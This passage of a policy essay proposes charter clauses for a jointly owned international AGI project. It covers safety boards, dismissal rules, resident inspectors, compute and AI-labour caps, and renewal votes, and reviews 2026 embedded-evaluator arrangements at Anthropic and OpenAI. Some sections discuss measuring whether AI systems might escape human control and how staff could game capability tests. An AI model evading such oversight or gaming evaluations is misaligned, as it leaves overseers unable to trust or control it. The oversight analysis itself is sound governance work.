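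Intelsat's members signed an interim agreement in 1964 and promised to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Forethought's proposal also starts with interim arrangements, and requires new ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The members would then have to reconsider the charter, as a government has to reconsider a director when a fixed term ends. But in 1964 the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink, so the United States was giving up power it would probably lose anyway. A country that led the development of AGI might become more dominant each year and have little reason to accept a smaller vote.

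In the 1960s, the US could build satellites without its allies, but it now depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for chipmaking machines. This dependence might protect the allies better than the draft's voting rules, at least until the project had enough chips or another supplier.

### A safety board for an American project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised US AGI project safer, but does not say whether the US should centralise development. Her main proposal is a board of civilian experts that Congress would authorise to block the project's most dangerous steps.

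At each checkpoint, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The checkpoints would come before the main training run, after it, before staff use the system internally, and whenever the system gets access to more data or equipment. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The board would have no authority over strategy, such as how to use the system against an adversary or whether to negotiate with one.

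This is close to the narrow body that Tucker's conditions support. It has a specific task, and the burden of proof is on the builders. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that safety and strategy overlap, since fear of falling behind a rival could make the board accept more risk. She also expects that nobody will be able to make a complete safety case for very advanced systems in time. The rule would therefore probably lead to long pauses, which would give a president in a hurry a strong reason to get rid of the board.

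She takes two American nuclear safety bodies as models for appointments. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress established in 1988, oversees safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's approval, no more than three from one party, and the law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. The department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations but need not follow them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, has a similar appointment process and makes binding rules.

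Both bodies have had trouble, either shortly before she wrote or since. Lee (2026), a member of the safety board, told Congress in a July 2026 letter that the Energy Department had explicitly denied eight of the board's requests for access in the latest reporting period. An article posted by the Los Alamos Study Group quotes her describing the problems as "the most significant in its history". The board could not, for instance, review electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas. The department had also withdrawn some of the board staff's long-standing access. The missing material includes schedules of highly hazardous activities, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

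This is the board's account of the dispute, but it resembles what happened in Lebanon, where the law also gave several officials a right to inspect. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have. The nuclear board's experience suggests that a statute has to specify what happens when the project refuses access.

Empty seats can also weaken a board. The GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that the nuclear board could be down to one member in October 2025, which would leave it unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings. The Arms Control Association complains in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) that the White House has still not nominated enough members.

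Dismissals are the other danger. Trump fired Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. Hanson was the first commissioner to be fired since the commission began in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025)). That principle is sensible for a department carrying out a president's policy, but it suits inspectors poorly because they are useful mainly when they disagree.

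After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the members of an AI safety board would probably have no protection from dismissal either. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) reads the ruling as covering the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The ruling concerned an agency that enforces the law against private parties, whereas the AI board would supervise a government project. That difference probably wouldn't protect the board's members, because private contractors would do much of the work and a power to veto the government's own project looks at least as executive as a power to fine a company. The board also could not claim the historical tradition that let the Fed keep its protection.

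Congress can still set procedural rules for such bodies. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before an agency may act, or a supermajority for its decisions. These rules would help an AI safety board more than they help the nuclear one, because an advisory board that loses members can only stop criticising, while a project that needs a board's approval for each step can't proceed without it. A president who dismissed three of five members would then stop the training run they were objecting to. This works only if the law calculates the required majority from all the seats, including empty ones, and the president could still appoint compliant replacements if the Senate confirmed them.

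A joint project might avoid part of the problem, because officials of an international organisation are not normally officers of the United States. But the treaty that gave them this protection would also make them harder for American voters to remove.

### The case against any single project

Even with a well-drafted charter, a government might control a single AI project badly. When there are several developers, overseers can compare them with one another. Outsiders could tell that Lebanon's central bank was in difficulty partly by comparing the interest it paid with rates elsewhere. A project that had banned all competing work would leave overseers no other developer to compare it with. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that such a project might employ many or most of the staff of today's AI companies. Forethought tentatively supports an international project, but lists abuse of power and slower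 innovation among the project's disadvantages compared with regulated private companies. It also worries that bureaucracy could lead to serious mistakes.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, that people and governments around the world buy their shares, and that the host government regulate them. He prefers to build on existing institutions because he thinks long-established property law is more likely to survive the arrival of AGI than an organisation invented for the purpose. Foreign rivals who owned part of a company would also have less reason to race against it or attack it.

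He argues that this would be fairer than a project belonging to the US alone. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the Gini coefficient of ownership worldwide, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. He puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. His fairness argument is weaker against a joint project, which would have more owners from the start than a US one. He objects that powerful states would not agree to a project run by the United Nations, that it would be slow, and that it could hardly keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

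Bostrom's plan has its own problem of control. He wants to make expropriating the company as difficult and costly as the law allows, and he wants governments to promise not to nationalise it. The host government could still ban a dangerous product or halt development, but these promises are meant to rule out a takeover like the one that ended Moses's control of Triborough. They resemble Triborough's bond covenants, although they would protect shareholders all over the world instead of a few lenders.

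Bostrom also takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, so his argument is mainly against government ownership. Having several companies would limit the power of each, but if one refused to build something harmful, another might build it for profit. A single developer could stop more easily. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the same point about a government project, which could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore it, though foreign competitors still might.

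The choice between one project and several therefore depends largely on whether a race or a concentration of power is the greater danger. The seven cases are evidence only about concentration of power. They suggest that a developer without competitors would be hard to control, especially if its overseers relied on it to understand the work. Someone who accepts this could still want a single project if they think a race would probably end in disaster.

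### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments are discussing supervision of AI more seriously than joint ownership of it. On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they want companies to test advanced systems before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also ask United Nations members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI passed agreed thresholds.

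Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands, all founders in Forethought's plan, supported the statement. The US, Britain and Japan, also founders in the plan, did not sign it, and neither did China, France or India. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's coming presidency of the G20.

In October the US and 16 other countries endorsed a different kind of initiative, a plan to use "Super Intelligence" to speed up scientific discovery and to give researchers more access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Sharing computers for research is very different from sharing control of the most capable systems, and Forethought's plan can't begin without American consent. The 21 countries could start on their proposed body without the US, because it would check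 other people's work and build nothing itself. But it could hardly verify what the leading American companies were doing unless the US government let its inspectors in.

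## Charter clauses that would keep a joint AI project under control

Forethought's draft treaty has no rule on who may dismiss the project's leaders or audit its work. Eight clauses could fill those gaps and several others. The numbers in them are judgement calls, since no case shows that a six-year term is safer than a seven-year one.

Suppose nine states own the project. The largest hosts much of it and has 40% of the votes. Two middle-sized members have 12% each, and six small ones have 6% each. Their governments meet in a council. A director runs the project, and a safety board of nine experts must approve each dangerous step, such as a large training run or a release. Approval takes six votes, even if some of the nine seats are empty.

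| Decision | Support needed in the council |
|---|---|
| Budget, choice of director, most other business | More than half of the votes, and five states |
| Renewing the charter | More than half of the votes, and six states |
| Adding a task, raising a risk limit, overruling the safety board | Two-thirds of the votes, and six states |
| Amending the charter | Two-thirds of the votes, and seven states |
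| Stopping a training run or a release for 14 days | Any three states |
| Keeping it stopped | Any five states |

The council counts states as well as votes so that the largest member can't take over by enlarging its share, as it could under Forethought's treaty text.

### 1. A closed list of tasks

> The project may use its systems only for the tasks listed in the annex, and only up to the compute limit stated there for each task.

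The European Central Bank bought more than €2 trillion of bonds under a general power to trade securities, and the Federal Reserve expanded its balance sheet about ninefold without seeking approval. Both acted lawfully, so the charter clause limits how much work the project may do as well as what kinds.

The hard part is deciding how specifically to describe the tasks. A general-purpose system can do nearly anything, so the annex has to list uses rather than abilities. "Medical research" is too broad, because it would cover experiments on dangerous viruses, but if the annex listed individual experiments, the director would have to go back to the council every week. Twenty or thirty entries might be manageable. The founders would also have to decide openly whether to allow military work, a decision that a vaguer charter would let them avoid.

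A director could evade the list by relabelling work. Much research makes a system both safer and more capable, so staff could record an ordinary training run as safety research. If, for example, the share of the project's compute recorded as safety research rose from 15% in the first year to 45% in the third, while the number of safety researchers stayed the same, inspectors should find out what the computers were doing. The project could also pay an outside company to do forbidden work, so the clause should cover every organisation that the project funds or controls.

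### 2. Members set the risk limits and staff choose the methods

The council sets the risk limits in public at least once a year, and the director chooses how to stay within them. The safety board decides whether a system has reached a limit.

Britain divides monetary policy in much the same way, but the Bank of England's target refers to an inflation figure that statisticians publish every month. AI has no equivalent figure, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the systems to do well on those tests.

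It therefore matters who judges whether a system has reached a limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

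A charter could require the project to stop whenever the board cannot rule out that a system has crossed a capability threshold. With a single threshold, this rule might have halted those July models even though both sides thought the risk was low. Two thresholds would work better, with work stopping only at the upper one. At the lower one, the director would have to run more tests and write a public letter, much as the Bank of England's governor must write one when inflation misses its target. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a wide gap between the abilities that staff must report and those that trigger a pause.

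The charter must also set how often the project tests a system as it grows. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the testing intervals in three companies' 2025 policies, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The last column shows how many tests each interval would require while effective compute grew a hundredfold.

| Company | Test after effective compute grows | Tests during a hundredfold increase |
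|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 times | 6 |
| Anthropic | 4 times | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 2 |

A joint project with no domestic competitor has little reason to choose a wider interval than the strictest company did.

Staff could evade a limit by training the system on the tests. The system would then do well on the usual tests but much worse on tests that inspectors had written that week. The members could also cheat by raising a limit just before a system reached it. Applying a higher limit only to systems whose training begins after the vote would partly prevent this.

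### 3. Single, staggered terms with split nomination

> Safety board members serve a single six-year term, and three seats fall vacant every two years. The project's largest member nominates candidates for two seats, the other members for four, and national academies of science for three. The director serves a single four-year term.

Robert Moses and Riad Salameh stayed in office for decades through reappointment, which this clause rules out. Because terms are staggered, even an alliance that controlled every nomination would need two rounds of appointments, two years apart, to choose a majority of the board. The director gets a shorter term because the people who build the system have a weaker claim to protection than the people who can stop it. Four years may be too short to finish a large programme, but a longer term would give one person more time to become irreplaceable.

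Governments can get around staggered terms by arranging early resignations or leaving seats empty. The American nuclear safety board has had too few members to work properly because nobody nominated replacements. Under the six-seat rule, three vacancies would give each remaining member a veto. The charter should therefore let another nominator fill any seat that has been empty for ninety days, and a replacement should serve only the rest of the old term.

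An "acting" director in a second year of service would be a sign that the charter was being evaded, as would a former director who returned as chief executive of the main contractor. A ban on holding other posts, during the term and for two years afterwards, would address the contractor job and also stop a director from holding many offices at once, as Robert Moses did.

### 4. Removal on named grounds, by an outside court

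> The council may seek to remove the director, a board member or an inspector only for serious misconduct, incapacity, hiding information from inspectors or disobeying a stop order. The person receives the evidence and has 21 days to answer. Three judges with no other tie to the project hold a hearing and decide within 60 days.

The charter should specify who holds the hearing, because in Lisa Cook's case the president who wanted to remove her chose the panel. The founders should agree on a list of judges before the project starts, when nobody knows whose case they will hear. The judges also need clearance to read secret files, because the case against the Latvian central bank governor Ilmārs Rimšēvičs failed when his government withheld the evidence.

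The standard of proof should be higher than suspicion but lower than a criminal conviction requires. The judges could allow a suspension if there were "sufficient indications" of misconduct, the test the EU's highest court used, and a removal only if misconduct was more likely than not.

The grounds for removal do not include a loss of confidence. Safety board members need that protection, but extending it to the director means the council may have to keep a director it distrusts for a while. The four-year term limits how long this can last, and the council can overrule the director in the meantime.

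A host government could easily get round this clause by cancelling an official's security clearance or visa, so that the official kept a seat on the board but could not enter the building. The charter should treat any measure that keeps an official from work for more than fourteen days as a removal, as the EU's judges did when Latvia suspended its central bank governor. An official could also evade removal by keeping a working password or a copy of the model weights, so access should end on the day a suspension begins.

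### 5. Limits on money, compute and AI labour

The council funds the project for three years at a time and takes back any surplus. The budget also caps compute and the work that AI systems do in place of staff. The project may not sign any contract that restricts the members' power to change or end the project.

Triborough escaped control by keeping its surplus and signing contracts that bound later legislatures. A three-year budget would spare the project a yearly fight with its largest funder while still letting governments use the budget as a check. If governments can't agree on the next budget, training should stop, but funding for security and inspection should continue for another year. Any surplus should go to the members' general budgets, so that the ministries supervising the project don't depend on its profits.

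A limit on money alone would not catch growth that comes from AI speeding up the project's own work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed. If it is roughly right, a project could do twice as much in a year without hiring anyone, and a council that watched only the payroll would not notice.

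The ceiling on AI labour could depend on how much work people can check. If 500 researchers can each properly review ten AI-run experiments a week, the project should run no more than 5,000 a week, even if its computers could handle more. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a related rule in which a board limits the authority of AI systems that do research, and supervision increases as the research speeds up.

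The obvious way to evade the compute ceiling is to accept free computers from a friendly government or company. The project would then get results that its recorded compute could not have produced. A long lease can also bind later councils, as a bond covenant would. If the director signed a ten-year lease in the last months of a budget, with a cancellation fee larger than the yearly budget, the next council would hardly be free to cancel it. The charter could cap such fees in advance, which would let suppliers allow for the risk in their prices.

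### 6. Resident inspectors whom the project cannot choose or dismiss

> The member states appoint and pay inspectors who work inside the project. The inspectors may enter any room, read any record and talk to any employee in private. If the project does not meet an inspector's request within 24 hours, training stops until it does.

Outside inspection separated the accountable bodies from the escaped ones better than any other feature. AI companies began to copy part of it in 2026 by letting outside researchers, called embedded evaluators or assessors, work on their premises. Before then, outsiders had often tested only a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is still using a model internally.

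Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users, so it shows the material to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

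That last power can matter a lot. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, mostly before the new arrangement. The team interviewed about fifteen employees but, as Lorica notes, did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, so readers knew that important evidence existed but could not check it.

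OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can see some of what OpenAI's researchers see, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

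| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI may request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
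| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, and selected tests and records | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the two sides first agreed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages.

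OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to talk to other employees. It also agreed that Transluce will publish which requests the company refused, and that the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's findings unredacted. A charter should copy both rules, because they make refusals visible and give someone above the managers the full text.

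Who should pay for evaluation is also unsettled. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its work. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December 2026.

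Critics doubt that any invited inspector can be an effective check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The last point seems right, since a company that invites inspectors can also dismiss them. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, so even an invited inspector can be useful. In a joint project, the governments would own the facilities, so inspectors would not need an invitation.

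The project would need enough inspectors. One for every fifty technical staff would mean twenty inspectors for a technical staff of 1,000. The 24-hour rule also lets inspectors halt work with a foolish request, so the safety board should be able to cancel a request, but it should have to record its reasons.

Managers who wanted to defeat inspection would usually obstruct inspectors indirectly rather than refuse them outright. They could steer inspectors towards well-prepared employees, overwhelm them with documents or offer them jobs. Answers that used to take a day would take ten, and staff would discuss important decisions only in person. Barring inspectors from working for the project for two years after they leave the inspectorate would deal with the job offers. To counter the other tactics, inspectors could regularly request information the director would prefer to keep private and record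 how long it takes to arrive.

### 7. A recorded override, with stopping easier than starting

> Any three states may stop a training run or a release for 14 days, and any five may keep it stopped. The council may overrule a refusal by the safety board only in a written order, which it publishes with the board's reasons. The order takes effect after 14 days and cannot permit a system that has crossed a risk limit.

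Canada's published directive is the model for the written order, and Australia's law adds the requirement to give both sides' reasons. Neither country makes it easier to stop than to start, because a central bank has no safe way to shut down. An AI project comes close to having one, although switching off a system that hospitals or armies already rely on could also do harm.

The number of states that can order a short stop determines how much trouble a hostile minority can cause. Suppose each state may join only one such stop a year.

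| States needed for a short stop | Most stops in a year | Most days lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 126 |
| 2 | 4 | 56 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 |
| 4 | 2 | 28 |

Requiring three states to order a halt is reasonable if 42 lost days are tolerable. If one state could order a halt alone, it could use that threat to extract concessions, while four states might take too long to assemble in an emergency. For the first hours, the project would still depend on the right of technical staff to halt a run themselves.

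Ministers will be tempted to telephone the director instead of signing an order. The main sign of such informal pressure would be a safety board that reversed a decision without a new test result. A log of every contact between ministers and the project's officials would help, though people can leave calls out of it. The director could also call a release a trial, so the charter should define release by the number of outside users, for example as any use by more than 1,000 people outside the project.

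Some orders will contain military secrets. For those orders, the council could publish the decision, the names of the states that voted for it and a summary, and send the full text to a committee in each member's parliament.

### 8. Expiry unless renewed, and a second team

> The permission to train new systems ends after five years unless the council renews it. A second team in another member state must be able to run, secure and shut down the current system, and must prove this in an unannounced drill every year.

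Triborough postponed its own end by refinancing its debt, and Hyman Rickover had no obvious successor. The renewal date addresses the first problem only if the project cannot change the date, so the council should vote on renewal no earlier than a year before expiry.

The threshold for renewing the charter should depend on how the votes are divided. If renewal took two-thirds of the votes, the largest member could end the project alone by withholding its 40%, much as Andrew Jackson ended the Second Bank of the United States, and that threat would give it powerful leverage in bargaining. Renewal instead takes more than half of the votes and the support of six states, so the largest member would need one middle-sized ally or two small ones to block it. Safety board members would continue their terms under a renewed charter.

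The second team would require the most resources. It might take a tenth of the staff, and good researchers may not want to spend years learning to run somebody else's system. The project could rotate people between the teams, as the Navy did unintentionally when its officers passed through Rickover's programme. A director who wanted to stay indispensable would give the second team weak recruits and old manuals. That team could then pass its drills only by calling the first team often, so inspectors should block those calls during drills.

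### Example one: only the present team can run it

Suppose the charter takes effect on 1 January 2028 and the first director's term ends on 31 December 2031. On 6 October 2031 she writes to the council to ask for two more years, saying that only her team understands the system and that replacing her now would be dangerous.

The inspectors order a drill. From 13 to 27 October the second team runs the system without any contact with the first, shuts it down and restores it. But the second team cannot prepare the next training run, because two of the steps are recorded only in three engineers' private notes. The director is wrong about running the system but right about training a new one.

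On 10 November the council votes on her request for a longer term. This would amend the charter, so it needs two-thirds of the votes and the support of seven states. The largest member, one middle-sized member and three small ones support her. They have 70% of the votes but are only five states, so the motion fails. A week later the council chooses a successor. Three of her former supporters accept the result, and the successor wins with the support of seven states that have 54% of the votes.

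The council also halts new training until the second team has learned the two missing steps, and it pays the three engineers to stay for six months. If the director had told the engineers to hide their notes from the inspectors, the council would have had grounds to remove her.

The outcome would be much worse if the second team had failed the whole drill. Like Rickover's superiors, the council would then be dependent on one man, and would have to either keep the director or switch off the system. If hospitals and armed forces had come to depend on the system, the threat to switch it off would hardly be credible. The safety board should therefore refuse to release any system until the second team has passed a drill on it, while the members can still do without it.

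### Example two: the largest member wants an early release

A new system is ready in January 2032, except for safety tests that will run until 1 June. The largest member wants to release it on 1 March, because a foreign rival is about to release its own. No test so far has shown that the system has crossed a risk limit.

| Date in 2032 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 January | A minister from the largest member telephones the new director, who logs the call and refers the request to the safety board |
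| 19 January | Four of nine board members vote for release, two fewer than the rule requires |
| 2 February | The council votes on an override; five states with 70% of the votes support it, one state too few |
| 16 February | The council votes again; one more small state has changed sides, and the override passes with six states and 76% |
| 1 March | The order would take effect, but the three remaining states use their right to a short stop |
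| 15 March | The stop ends, since only three states want to prolong it, and the release goes ahead |

The largest member gets its way eleven weeks before the tests end. The charter's rules have delayed it by two weeks, and six governments have had to support the decision by name. Anyone who thinks the board should have the last word will count this as a failure. But a board that no government could overrule would be hard to reconcile with democratic control, and its refusal might be a mistake if the rival's system were more dangerous.

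Suppose the small state changed its mind because the largest member offered it a new data centre between the two votes. The largest member would have bought that vote, but it would still count as ordinary consent under the voting rule. The charter could require members to disclose any deal they make with one another within six months of an override, though a promise of future help would be hard to detect.

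The clauses would also help little if the largest member sent soldiers to the data centres. Forethought proposes placing data centres abroad and encrypting the weights so that no state can unlock them alone, and these measures would protect better against that.

### Where the clauses pull against each other

An expiry date weakens the promise that justified independence. Members agree to stop if a system proves dangerous, but if that promise lapses in 2032, rivals know when to expect a race. The eighth clause therefore ends only the permission to train new systems. The risk limits, inspection and joint custody of the weights should continue until the council amends the charter. The founders should set aside money at the start to pay for these after the project closes.

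Expiry also raises costs. A data centre that costs $15 billion and lasts fifteen years costs $1 billion a year before interest. If its builders can count on only five years of use, they have to recover $3 billion a year. The members could pay the difference or guarantee to buy the data centre. A long lease would be cheaper, but it would bring back the problem of contracts that bind later governments.

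Secrecy is a fairly weak argument against inspectors. Adding twenty inspectors to a technical staff of 1,000 raises the expected number of leaks by 2% if the inspectors are as trustworthy as the staff. A greater danger is that an inspector will give one government secrets that the others did not mean to share with it. Having inspectors from different countries work in pairs would make this harder but slow them down. The second team creates a larger security problem than the inspectors do because it needs a working copy of the system at another site.

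A joint project needs a different redaction rule from the one companies use. Anthropic removed evidence partly to avoid helping competitors, and a joint project would have the same worry about foreign rivals, but that is no reason to hide evidence from its own members. All nine governments should get the inspectors' full report, and a panel of the council, not the director, should decide what to leave out of the public version. Nine governments are more likely to leak a report than one company is, so members might have to read the most sensitive technical details in a reading room at the project.

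Deadlock is the hardest conflict to resolve because every default favours somebody. Under these clauses, the project cannot release a system if the safety board is divided, train one without a budget, or create new ones if renewal fails. This will reassure someone who mainly fears an accident, but someone who mainly fears that a hostile state will develop advanced AI first may see it as the charter's worst feature, since four of the nine states could close the project by refusing to renew it, even if together they held only 24% of the votes.

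The founders could soften this by allowing one six-month extension if a renewal vote fails. The extension should not run until members agree on something better, because anyone who gained from the delay would then have a reason to block agreement.
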